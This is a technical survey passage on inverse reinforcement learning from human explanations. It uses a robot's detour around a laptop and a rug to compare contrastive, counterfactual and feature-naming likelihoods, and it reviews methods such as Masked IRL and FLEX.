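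Then 148 new participants each taught one of three programs. The literal learner applied the regression as described. The pragmatic learner added two rules of thumb: a feature mentioned without sentiment is probably good, and unmentioned features are probably not worth pursuing. The third program was a small neural network trained on the human conversations to predict the reward weights directly.

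| Learner | Average score with live teachers (% of the maximum) |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 12.9), but the network was not statistically distinguishable from the literal learner. The human learners had some advantage over the programs because they could see their score. The pragmatic rules helped most with descriptive feedback. In a separate test on descriptive messages alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

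Those rules suit the game, in which teachers mostly name things worth collecting. They would fail badly if applied unchanged to "I went round because of the laptop". The sentence contains no obviously positive or negative word, so the pragmatic learner would infer that the teacher likes passing laptops and, because the rug isn't mentioned, dislikes crossing rugs. The literal learner would assign the sentence a sentiment of zero and become nearly certain that the laptop doesn't matter. The words "went round" and "because of" show that the teacher was avoiding the laptop, but a sentiment score ignores them. The network also mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data.

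### Parsers and their errors

Much of the grounding in that experiment was done by hand. Sumers and colleagues trained a classifier on 685 labelled utterances to recognise the three forms of feedback, and it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect). To find the features, they wrote search patterns that matched words such as "pink", "magenta" and "purple". This works when the vocabulary is only a few colours and shapes, but a household robot would need new patterns for every kitchen.

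A language model can do this step without task-specific patterns. The learner's designer gives it the list of features, a description of the behaviour and the teacher's sentence, and asks which features the teacher is referring to and what the teacher claims about them. The learner then uses the model's answer in the likelihood as if the teacher had written it in formal notation. Masked IRL, for instance, uses a language model to infer from a command which parts of the scene the reward may depend on.

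The likelihood should allow for parser errors. Suppose a teacher with the reward Laptop always blames the laptop, a teacher with the reward Rug always blames the rug, and the parser confuses the two objects one time in ten. When the parser returns "laptop", the likelihood ratio for Laptop over Rug is 9 to 1, however clearly the teacher spoke. A learner that treats the parse as certain would rule out Rug. Repeating the sentence may not help, because a parser that misreads a phrase once is likely to misread it again, and the learner would count the same error several times.

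### Three readings of the example sentence

Even with a perfect parser, a method needs a formal definition of "because of". "I went round because of the laptop" has at least three reasonable formal readings, and which candidate rewards fit the explanation depends on the reading chosen.

On a counterfactual reading, the sentence means that the teacher would have gone straight if the laptop had not been there. The learner can check this by removing the laptop from its model of the room and planning again. The straight route then returns −2 − b and the detour still returns −4, so the claim holds when b is less than 2. For a noisy teacher, the learner can use the probability of going straight in the room without the laptop.

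On a relevance reading, the sentence means only that the laptop matters to the reward, so a is greater than 0. The learner keeps every reward that meets this condition and discards the rest, which requires no planning. This claim is weaker than "only the laptop matters", which would also rule out Both.

The chosen-message reading treats the sentence as one of several the teacher could have used. Suppose the alternatives are "because of the laptop", "because of the rug" and "because of the laptop and the rug", and the teacher picks at random among those that name only objects the reward penalizes. A teacher with the reward Laptop has one such sentence, while a teacher with the reward Both has three. A later section assumes instead that the teacher tries to be informative.

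| Candidate reward | Counterfactual: probability of going straight without the laptop (β = 1) | Relevance: does the laptop have a cost? | Chosen message: probability of this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.881 | Yes | 1 |
| Rug | 0.119 | No | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Neither | 0.881 | No | 0 |

The hypothesis that the teacher objects to neither object does well on the counterfactual reading, because such a teacher would go straight in any case. But the three detours already count heavily against this hypothesis.

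All three readings favour Laptop over Rug. The odds of Laptop against Both are about 1.8 to 1 under the counterfactual reading, 1 to 1 under the relevance reading, and 3 to 1 under the chosen-message reading. The last figure depends on the list of alternative sentences. If the teacher could name only one object at a time, a teacher with Both would have two true sentences to choose from instead of three, and the odds would fall to 2 to 1.

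The readings differ more when the teacher has more than enough reason to take the detour. Suppose the laptop and the rug each carry a penalty of 3. Without the laptop, the straight route would return −5, so the teacher would still prefer the detour, and "because of the laptop" is probably false as a counterfactual. It is true as a statement of relevance, and many people would say it without feeling they had misled anyone. A learner that uses the counterfactual reading would then underestimate the penalty for the rug.

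All three readings assume that the teacher and the learner divide the world into the same features. The experiments arranged this in advance. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assumed that the learner already had the relevant features, designers supplied the task templates in the work that followed, and Sumers and colleagues built their game from colours and shapes that are easy to name. Outside an experiment, the teacher may say "laptop" and mean the charging cable on the floor beside it. If the learner has no feature for cables, all three readings will assign the penalty to the laptop. When someone moves the laptop to another desk and leaves the cable behind, the robot will go over the cable.

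## Using explanations that compare the chosen action with another

A contrastive explanation compares what the teacher did with an alternative, as in "Going round was better than going straight". It needs little translation because each side of the comparison is an action or a route whose value the learner can already compute under any candidate reward. How much the learner gains depends on which alternative the teacher mentions. In the coffee room, the obvious alternative doesn't help the learner choose between the laptop and the rug.

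### The probability of a comparison

The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule with two options. Suppose the teacher took action a, considers an alternative a′ in the same state, and judges a to be better. If the teacher's judgements are noisy in the same way as their choices, the probability of that verdict is

P(a better than a′) = exp(βQ(a)) / (exp(βQ(a)) + exp(βQ(a′))),

where Q(a) is short for Q(s, a), or for the return when a is a whole route. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βQ(a)) gives

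P(a better than a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(a) − Q(a′)])).

The probability of each verdict depends only on the difference between the two values. If the values are equal, both verdicts are equally likely. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. It also follows from the policy over all actions, because the terms for the other actions cancel when the learner considers only a and a′.

To fit weights, the learner needs the gradient of the logarithm:

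∂ log P/∂θₖ = β(1 − P) [∂Q(a)/∂θₖ − ∂Q(a′)/∂θₖ].

The factor 1 − P is close to zero when the current reward already predicts the verdict, so a comparison changes the weights most when the current reward gives the verdict a low probability. The bracketed term resembles the one in MLIRL, except that MLIRL compares the teacher's action with the average over all actions and this formula compares it with one named alternative. In a room with two routes, the two gradients are the same.

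With more routes they differ, and a well-chosen alternative can be very informative. Suppose the room had a third route that takes 3 steps and passes the laptop on bare floor. Its return would be −7 under Laptop, −3 under Rug, −5 under Both and −3 under Neither. A teacher would judge the detour better than this third route with probability 0.953 under Laptop, 0.269 under Rug, 0.731 under Both and 0.269 under Neither. The two routes differ only by one step and in whether they pass the laptop, so the teacher's judgment gives evidence about the laptop's cost a but not about the rug's cost b.

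The learner therefore has to know which alternative the teacher has in mind. A teacher who says only "The detour was better" hasn't named one. A teacher with the reward Rug might mean that the detour is better than the straight route. If the learner assumes the comparison is with the third route, it will treat a true statement about the rug as evidence against the laptop.

The formula also treats the pair of routes as given. This suits a teacher who is asked "Which of these two is better?" But a teacher who volunteers a comparison also chooses which routes to compare, and that choice may itself be informative. A later section discusses this.

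### Restating the choice

The actual coffee room has no third route, so "The detour was better" can only mean better than going straight. The probability of this statement is 0.881 under Laptop, Rug and Both, and 0.119 under Neither. These probabilities are the same as for a single detour, because the teacher has restated the choice without giving a reason for it.

If the teacher made a new judgement when giving the explanation, the learner can count the statement as a fourth detour, which raises the odds against Neither from about 400 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1. If the teacher was only reporting the preference that had already led them to take the detour, the statement adds no evidence, and a learner that multiplies it in counts the same judgement twice. Laptop, Rug and Both remain tied in either case.

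### Describing a changed situation

To break the tie, the teacher has to compare routes in a room where the laptop and the rug are in separate places. They can describe such a room without setting it up. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) count this among the advantages of language as a source of information about rewards. People can talk about actions and features that aren't physically present, including rare or dangerous ones that the learner has never encountered.

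"Without the laptop I would have gone straight" is a statement of this kind. It makes the same claim as "because of the laptop" on the counterfactual reading, so the learner again removes the laptop and replans. The comparison formula then gives a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−β(2 − b))).

The laptop's penalty no longer appears in the comparison, so the statement is evidence only about the rug. "Without the rug I would still have gone round" is evidence only about the laptop, because the straight route's return is −2 − a once the rug is removed.

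| Candidate reward | "The detour was better" | "Without the laptop I would have gone straight" | "Without the rug I would still have gone round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Rug | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The statement "Without the laptop I would have gone straight" favours Laptop over Rug by 7.4 to 1 but doesn't distinguish Laptop from Neither, so the learner still needs the detours to tell those two apart. The detours are evidence that the penalties for the laptop and the rug add up to more than 2, and the statement is evidence that the rug's penalty is less than 2.

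Both is harder to dismiss, because the odds of Laptop over Both are only 1.8 to 1. Even with a perfectly reliable teacher, they couldn't exceed 2 to 1, since a teacher with the reward Both could sincerely predict either route. Adding "Without the rug I would still have gone round" raises the odds to 3.1 to 1, if the teacher's errors in the two judgements are independent.

The statement about the laptop also makes MLIRL adjust a and b by different amounts, which the detours never did. Suppose the learner starts at a = b = 2 with β = 1. The three detours push both weights up at a rate of 0.36, while the statement pushes b down at a rate of 0.5 and doesn't affect a. Overall, a rises at 0.36 and b falls at 0.14, so the statement shifts more of the penalty onto the laptop. The weights still don't converge. Unless the designer requires them to be zero or more, b will eventually turn negative, and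 the learner will infer that the teacher prefers to walk on rugs.

Someone also has to decide what a changed situation includes, such as whether removing the laptop also removes its charging cable or the desk. The learner plans in the room its model produces, which may differ from the room the teacher imagines when answering.

The figure of 0.881 also depends on the assumption that the teacher imagines one particular trip and is as likely to make errors in the imagined trip as in a real one. A teacher who instead reports what they would usually do would always say "I would have gone straight" under Laptop and never under Rug, so a learner who heard this could rule out Rug. A later section covers the empirical questions of which is closer to what people do and whether they can report such things accurately at all.

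Some work on IRL uses "what if" for counterfactuals that the algorithm estimates without any statement from the teacher. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) deals with learners that have only a fixed batch of recorded decisions and can't try out other actions. It builds on an older IRL method that searches for a policy that collects nearly the same features as the expert. In each round, that method needs to know which features a candidate policy would collect, but the records show only the results of the expert's choices. The learner therefore estimates the outcomes of actions the expert did not take and uses those estimates to evaluate the candidate. In the coffee room, the learner would predict that the straight route leads past a laptop and over a rug. It needs that prediction to compute Q(a′), but it still has to find out whether the teacher objects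 to passing the laptop or crossing the rug.

### Saying how much worse the alternative is

A teacher can also say how much worse the other action would have been, as in "Going straight would have been 2 points worse." The gap between the routes is a + b − 2, so the learner can conclude that a + b = 4, or roughly 4 if it allows for error. Laptop, Rug and Both satisfy this equally well. As with the detours, the learner can work out the total penalty but not how it is divided between a and b.

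It does solve two problems that the detours alone did not. The weights no longer grow without limit, because a total penalty of 10 would contradict the teacher. The learner can also estimate β, which it couldn't do from choices in this room alone. If the teacher takes the detour on 22 trips out of 25, the odds of a detour are 22 to 3, and their natural logarithm is about 2. Dividing that by the known gap of 2 gives a β of about 1.

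Sizes are much more useful when the teacher gives them for a changed situation. "Without the laptop, going straight would have been 2 points better" means that 2 − b = 2, so the penalty for the rug is 0. Since the two penalties total 4, the penalty for the laptop must be 4. The teacher's two numbers therefore determine both unknown penalties. If the teacher's figures have a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, this second statement favours Laptop over Both by 7.4 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 for the same statement without a number.

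Few people think in points, so they may find it easier to answer in the task's own units, for example "I'd have gone round even if it took five steps, but not if it took seven." Taken at face value, this answer puts a + b between 3 and 5. It consists of two ordinary comparisons in rooms with longer detours, so the learner can use the comparison formula without a separate model of how people estimate numbers.

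An explanation can also give the value of one feature instead of the size of the difference between two routes. The messages in the 2022 model by Sumers and colleagues include descriptions that pair one feature with one value, such as blue and −2. A learner that takes such a description literally discards every reward in which that feature has a different value. "The laptop is worth −4" would eliminate Rug, Both and Neither at once. A comparison of two routes gives the learner only the difference between their totals, so the learner may need several comparisons to eliminate the same rewards.

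*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) tests numerical contrasts in the opposite direction, to explain a learned reward to a person. It contrasts pairs of trajectories and the rewards they receive, then trains a model on these contrasts as a stand-in for the human reader. The model learned the reward only imperfectly. The same limit would apply to a robot learning from such contrasts, since exact rewards for a few pairs of trajectories leave much undetermined about the rewards for others.

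### The 2020 pilot study

The pilot by Tulli and colleagues used explanations of this numerical kind. They define an explanation as information that conveys causality by comparing counterfactuals, in particular the reward a different action would have brought. In the pilot, two programs played against each other in a game based on Papi's Minicomputer, a system for introducing children to arithmetic. The explainer planned its moves by searching three moves ahead, and the learner started with no prior knowledge.

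The learner used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x) − Q(s, a)],

where x runs over the actions available in s′. Tulli and colleagues set α to 0.8 and γ to 0.99. The learner could get the contents of an update from its own play or from two kinds of teaching.

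- For demonstrations, the explainer picked 10 states at random, chose a move in each, and passed on the state, the move, the next state and the reward.
- For explanations, the explainer took the position it was in and the move it was about to make, chose up to three alternative moves at random, and passed on where each would lead and how much more or less reward it would bring.

A template could turn an explanation into an English sentence such as "I am doing [action], which gives [reward], because doing [alternative] would lead to [state] and give [difference] fewer points." The learner received the numbers directly, so it never had to interpret the sentence. It added the stated difference to the reward of the explainer's actual move and updated its table as if it had tried the alternative itself. In the coffee-room example, if the detour returns −4 and going straight returns 2 less, the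 learner would enter −6 for going straight.

Tulli and colleagues compared a learner that had only its own experience with learners that also received demonstrations, explanations, or both. They ran 100 trials of each condition and stopped a trial when the learner had seen 100,000 examples across all sources. They expected the learner with both kinds of teaching to be fastest and the learner with neither to be slowest.

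The learner with explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of its games. Demonstrations gave a slight advantage, mainly early in training. Adding demonstrations to explanations did not improve the results. Tulli and colleagues conclude that, overall, the data did not confirm their hypothesis. They suspect that the form of teaching mattered less than other settings of the learning algorithm, and that combining demonstrations and explanations may have interfered with how the learner represented the task.

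The lead of explanations over demonstrations is weak evidence that contrasts make better teaching material. The explanations concerned positions that came up in actual play, while the demonstrations came from random positions that the learner might never reach, so the difference could be due to where the examples came from. The comparison also matched the number of examples but not the amount of play. A learner got 11 examples per step from demonstrations and at most 4 from explanations, so 250 examples took about 23 steps with demonstrations and at least 62 with explanations. Comparing learners after the same number of steps could rank the conditions differently. The game was also easy. Learners began to outplay the explainer within 250 examples, which left little room for any kind of teaching to help. Tulli and colleagues report averages but no statistical test.

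A more basic limitation for reward learning is that every example, even the demonstrations, included its reward, so the learner never had to infer what the explainer wanted. It was solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which another player supplied some of the data. The pilot is therefore evidence about whether contrasts can speed up learning once someone has turned them into numbers, but not about whether a learner can recover an unknown reward from them. Tulli and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a better way to compare the two types of information.

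### Contrasts inside maximum-likelihood IRL

Tulli later pursued that suggestion. According to her website, her doctoral thesis, completed at Instituto Superior Técnico in Portugal in March 2023, treats AI agents' explanations, such as contrastive examples, as learning signals. After one of her supervisors introduced her to IRL, she began to ask how learning from demonstrations could use information about causes. She wanted a learner that could ask "why should I do that" instead of only fitting a function from states and actions to rewards. Her published code includes a notebook for reproducing the results of a paper titled *Contrastive Examples in Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

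The simplest way to carry out what that title describes is to add the comparison likelihood to Vroman's objective. What follows is a reconstruction from those two parts, and Tulli's own likelihood may differ. Let D be the demonstrated pairs of state and action, and let C be a set of contrasts, each with a state s, the action a that the teacher took and an alternative a′ that the teacher judged worse. The learner then maximises

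L(θ) = Σ_D log π(a | s) − Σ_C log(1 + exp(−β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)])).

The first sum is the MLIRL log-likelihood and the second is the logarithm of the comparison formula. MLIRL's planning step already produces a value for every action in every state, including actions the teacher never took, so comparing two actions in the same situation takes almost no extra computation. The "without the laptop" statement takes more, because the learner also has to plan in the changed room, and has to do so again each time it adjusts the weights. With statements about 20 different changed rooms, each gradient step would require 21 rounds of planning.

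If all the contrasts are about the original coffee room, this objective has the same tie as before, however many contrasts the teacher gives. To benefit from the method, a designer has to collect contrasts with alternatives that each differ from the teacher's choice in one feature, or contrasts about changed situations.

A program that explains itself is also an unusually convenient teacher because, unlike a person, it can look up and report the exact value of any action, including the one it rejected. Tulli's published code also includes a multiplayer game with a chat window for collecting counterfactual explanations from people working on a task together. These data could show which alternatives people mention unprompted, which the comparison likelihood takes as given.

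### Preferences with marked steps

Another approach starts from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person watches two recorded trajectories and says which is better. The learner usually fits a reward using the comparison formula, with whole returns in place of Q. Karalus (2024), in *Tell Me Why*, argues that this interface is too limited because the person cannot say why they prefer one trajectory. In his method, the person also marks the steps that mattered most to their preference.

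Suppose the straight route in the coffee room passes the laptop on its first step and crosses the rug on its second. The teacher prefers the detour, which leaves the usual tie between Laptop and Rug, and then marks one step of the straight route as the reason. Assume for illustration that the teacher chooses the step by the Boltzmann rule, so costlier steps are more likely to be marked. The first step costs 1 + a and the second costs 1 + b. At β = 1, the teacher marks the first step with probability 0.982 under Laptop, 0.018 under Rug, and 0.5 under Both or Neither. A mark on the first step therefore favours Laptop over Rug by about 55 to 1, more than any single comparison in the table above. Marking a step is also easier for a person, who points at something they have just watched instead of predicting their own behaviour in a room that doesn't exist.

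Karalus evaluated the method in several simulations in which a program took the human's place. A simulated teacher that computes its marks from the true reward will mark the right steps more consistently than a person skimming a video. Such tests can therefore show that a learner can use good marks, but they give little evidence of how good people's marks would be.

A mark identifies a moment in the recording, and one moment can involve several features. If the laptop stood at the edge of the rug, the robot would pass the laptop and cross the rug on the same step. The mark would then leave Laptop, Rug and Both tied again, and the teacher would have to name the feature.

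## Using explanations that say which features matter

"I went round because of the laptop" names a feature, so the learner doesn't have to infer which moment or alternative route the teacher has in mind. It still needs an assumption about the rug, which the teacher didn't mention. The omission could mean that the rug carries no penalty, that its penalty is smaller than the laptop's, or only that the teacher stopped after one reason. Methods that learn from named features differ mainly in which of these they assume.

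### Hard masks

A feature mask is a list with a one for each feature the reward may depend on and a zero for every other feature. A hard mask sets the weight of each feature marked zero to zero, and the learner fits the remaining weights to the demonstrations. If "because of the laptop" gives the laptop a one and the rug a zero, the rug's cost b must be 0. This rules out Rug and Both, leaving Laptop and Neither. The detours had already made Neither unlikely, so the explanation breaks the tie in favor of Laptop.

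A strict mask would also remove the penalty for steps, because the teacher didn't mention them. The learner therefore has to exempt features already known to matter from the mask. Without a step penalty, even the slightest dislike of laptops would justify a detour of any length.

The mask works if the teacher has listed every reason. If the truth is Both, the learner has already given it a probability of zero, and no later demonstration can raise that. Suppose someone takes the laptop away but leaves the rug, and the teacher makes ten more trips, going straight on five and taking the detour on five. Under Both, the two routes now return −4 each, so the learner should expect an even split. The ten trips are about 77 times as probable under Both as under Laptop, but the learner will still treat the five detours as mistakes. If it estimates β from these trips, the estimate will imply that the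 teacher chooses at random.

The error also affects what the robot does. If the detour took 3 steps instead of 4, the teacher would prefer it (reward −3) to crossing the rug (reward −4), but a robot that had masked the rug would go straight across.

### Soft feature naming

A softer model treats the named feature as a noisy choice among features. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their learner assumes that a person names feature f with probability

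P(f | θ) = exp(β|θ_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β|θᵢ ΔΦᵢ|),

where ΔΦ_f is the difference in feature f between the two trajectories. The product θ_f ΔΦ_f is that feature's contribution to the difference in return. (Basu and colleagues print the formula in two versions. The other one takes the absolute value of ΔΦ_f alone, so people would be least likely to name the features they most dislike. The version above matches the one they used to estimate β.)

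In the coffee room, the contributions of the laptop and the rug are a and b. At β = 1, a teacher who must choose between the words "laptop" and "rug" says "laptop" with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). This probability is 0.982 under Laptop, 0.018 under Rug, and 0.5 under Both or Neither, the same values as for marking a step.

The word favours Laptop over Both by only 2 to 1. In this model, silence about the rug means that the rug probably didn't contribute much more than the laptop did, though it may still have contributed. Even with a perfectly reliable teacher, the word has a probability of 0.5 under Both, so the soft model never becomes a hard mask and more evidence can still change the learner's conclusion. After the ten trips without the laptop, the odds favour Both over Laptop by 39 to 1.

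These figures exclude steps from the features the teacher can name, because extra steps are a reason against the detour. The formula as written would include them, and a teacher with the reward Neither would then name "steps" 79 per cent of the time as the reason for taking the longer route. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that allows a feature only if its contribution has the right sign, but they chose to model the two answers as independent given the reward, so that a person can misjudge the comparison and still name the right feature.

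They tested the method on driving preferences with seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. In simulations with 20 different true rewards, a learner that asked both questions found the true weights faster than one that asked only for comparisons. This held when the simulated users made errors at rates estimated from a few real people. When the simulated users were less reliable than the learner assumed, its performance fell towards that of the comparison-only learner.

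Letting people answer "I don't know" also helped. For one true reward, this option raised the probability the learner gave to the right weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the learner also tried to predict who would skip which question, that probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the user to help, and they suspect that the model interfered with the rule for choosing questions.

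Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In test scenes, they chose the car trained with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. Each feature question asked for two answers, though, so the comparison controls for the number of questions but not for effort.

### Silence as extra data, or as no change

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) creates new training data from the features a teacher doesn't mention. The teacher compares two options and describes which features decided the choice. The learner assumes that every other feature was irrelevant, swaps the values of those features between the two options, and keeps the teacher's preference. For example, suppose the teacher prefers a detour on bare floor to a straight route across the rug and past the laptop, and mentions only the laptop. The learner then adds a new comparison in which a detour across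 the rug is better than a straight route past the laptop on bare floor.

The invented detour has a return of −4 − b, and the invented straight route has a return of −2 − a. The table shows the probability of that verdict at β = 1 next to the figures for the other two methods.

| Candidate reward | Hard mask: still allowed? | Soft naming: probability of "laptop" | Swapped comparison: probability of the verdict |
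|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Rug | No | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Both | No | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| Neither | Yes | 0.5 | 0.119 |

The swapped comparison favours Laptop over Both by 7.4 to 1. This is much stronger evidence than soft naming gives, but later evidence can still outweigh it. If Both is correct, the teacher would disagree with the verdict the learner has attributed to them.

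Peng and colleagues distinguish two versions of the assumption. A feature could be irrelevant in general, so the learner can give it any value, or irrelevant only to this comparison, so the learner should swap only the values it has observed. They chose the narrower version because it is more cautious.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms with six features, and combined the swaps with direct questions about single features, such as which mushroom has the better colour. The learner needed fewer comparisons than one trained on overall preferences alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Answers from 36 online participants showed the same pattern. But the researchers had given these participants reward functions and trained them to calculate scores, so the participants could tell which features mattered without examining their own motives.

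In the driving and robot-arm experiments in *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person nudges the robot and speaks at the same time, and a language model marks the features the words refer to. The method interprets silence about a feature as meaning that its weight should stay as it is. The learner's prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on its current estimate, with variance α(r + ε), where r is 1 for a marked feature and 0 for the rest, and ε is small. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, a nudge that would have raised both penalties by about 1 raises the laptop's by 1.01 and the rug's by 0.01. The rug's penalty therefore stays near its earlier value, whether that was 2 or 0. If it was 0, the result looks much like a hard mask until evidence from many nudges accumulates.

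This suits a correction better than a first explanation. A passenger who says "slow down near schools" has probably accepted the choice of lane, but a teacher explaining a detour to a robot that knows nothing about their preferences hasn't approved the robot's initial guess about how much they care about rugs.

### Masked IRL

Masked IRL gets its mask from a language model. Hwang and colleagues train a single reward model for many preferences. It takes a command and the current state and returns a reward. The state is a list of 19 numbers: 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, 3 each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and 1 for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the command and a description of these numbers, then goes through them one at a time, giving each a one or a zero. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should give ones to the positions of the hand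 and the laptop.

A command such as "Stay away" doesn't name the object to avoid, so it isn't enough to build a mask. Hwang and colleagues therefore give GPT-5 the command, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same endpoints. They prompt it to identify the objects that explain the difference between the two paths and to rewrite the command to name them. If the demonstration stays further from the table than the shortest path does, the command becomes "Stay away from the table". When the demonstration avoids two objects, the model should return a command for each, and each command becomes a separate training example.

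In the coffee room, this would return one command about the laptop and another about the rug, since the detour avoids both. Clarification helps only if the demonstration treats the objects differently. The learner also uses the same demonstration to fit the reward, so a misleading motion can affect both the command and the fit.

The model then minimises

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ).

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under maximum-entropy IRL, with the command as an input to the reward. For the second term, the learner takes each state in a demonstration, adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one masked-out number at a time, and measures how much the reward changes:

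L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|,

where ℓ is the command, mⱼ is the mask entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number. The model can still read every part of the state, but it incurs a cost for using parts that the mask marks as irrelevant.

L_IRL uses the probability of a trajectory given the command, but no part of the objective gives the probability that a teacher with a particular reward would phrase the command that way. L_mask is a constraint derived from the words, and it works like a prior that depends on the command, under which any feature the command doesn't mention probably has zero weight.

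With a linear reward, applying the noise to the rug changes the reward by b/2 on average, so the mask loss is proportional to the rug's cost, b. Let c be the loss per point of that cost. In the original coffee room, any c above zero eventually drives b to zero, because the laptop's cost can explain the detours equally well without adding to the mask loss. On the ten trips without the laptop, its cost can't explain the detours, so the demonstrations favor a positive b. If the same mask applies to these trips, b settles at about 1.6 when c = 1, a little below the true value of 2, but stays at zero when c is above 3.8. The choice of λ is therefore an assumption about how completely teachers list their reasons. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on the real robot.

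They compared this loss with two baselines. One, based on the language-conditioned method of Fu and colleagues, gives the reward model the command but no mask. The other applies a hard mask, setting the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the reward model. They also tested both masking methods with perfect masks taken from the true preference. They scored each method by its win rate, which is how often the learned reward picks the better of two unseen trajectories.

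Masked IRL matched or beat the unmasked baseline throughout, by up to 15 per cent, and generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. The hard mask needed up to 33 per cent more demonstrations to reach comparable performance, and the unmasked baseline needed about 4.7 times as many. The hard mask also beat the unmasked baseline when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as demonstrations increased. This was probably because it had deleted information that the learner could have used from the extra demonstrations.

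GPT-4o's errors were mostly in one direction. Hwang and colleagues tested it on ambiguous commands, using preferences about a single object. They measured precision (the share of marked numbers that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant numbers that the model marked).

| Command | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

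With clear commands, the model marked every relevant number, but about one in five of the numbers it marked was unnecessary. With ambiguous commands, nearly half were unnecessary. Clarifying the commands first removed many of the unnecessary numbers but did not reduce omissions, which are the errors a hard mask can't correct.

The clarified commands included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Masked IRL with clarified commands had a 21.4 per cent higher win rate on new preferences than the unmasked baseline with ambiguous ones. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in someone's home would have no way to identify.

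Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations by guiding a real robot arm by hand. The trajectories that Masked IRL then selected lost 44.8 per cent less reward than the baseline's when GPT-4o supplied the masks, and 59.4 per cent less when the masks were perfect. In the simulations, Hwang and colleagues derived each command from the true preference, so a feature the command didn't mention normally had no weight, and people who give only some of their reasons would be a harder test.

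### FLEX

A mask can only select from the features the learner already has. FLEX, the system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can edit the list of features. A person watches the robot and types a correction, and then a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order.

1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the current features can account for the correction. If they can't, it proposes one new feature and writes the code that computes it.
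2. **Generalise.** The model states the purpose behind the correction and widens any feature that fits it. "Don't spill on my phone too" turns distance to the laptop into distance to electronics.
3. **Mask.** For each feature in turn, the model decides whether it belongs to the smallest set the robot needs, and FLEX removes it if it doesn't.

Masking comes last so that it applies to the features in their final form. FLEX then fits the weights to demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL, as in the coffee room but with the new list of features. It uses words only to determine which features exist and learns how much each one matters from the demonstrations, so if someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further".

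The designers write down a likelihood for the words, P(ℓ | Φ*, Φ), where Φ* is the person's feature list and Φ is the robot's, but they never compute it. Instead, the language model proposes a new list directly, and the designers treat it as an approximation of the most probable one. If the person doesn't mention a feature, the robot can drop it unless the instruction, the earlier corrections or common sense suggest otherwise. In the coffee room, "Stay away from the laptop" would probably remove the rug from the robot's list. Saying "Mind the rug" could restore it, but later detours around the rug couldn't, because the fit would have no rug weight to adjust.

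The experiments compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that starts from an exhaustive list and only masks features, and a single prompt that asks for the whole new list. On small grid worlds, each method's behaviour was scored from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
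| Only masks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In 105 separate trials of each operation, adding produced the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time, generalising 5.7 per cent and masking 3.8 per cent.

A longer test with a simulated robot arm used five corrections in a row and changed the objects between them. In the fourth stage of one sequence, a phone lies over the laptop. The robot avoids the phone only because it avoids the laptop, and the person sees nothing wrong and approves. Once the laptop is removed, the robot has no reason to avoid the phone. This is the same problem as in the coffee room, except that here the person's approval hides it. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse with more corrections.

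Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed corrections for FLEX, the adding method and the masking method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding their intent, and higher than the adding method for task performance and for leaving other behaviour alone. Differences in ease of use were not significant. The participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods made the robot move erratically, and they taught preferences the designers had assigned them. In a separate offline test, FLEX learned the right reward from their typed corrections and expert demonstrations on a real arm.

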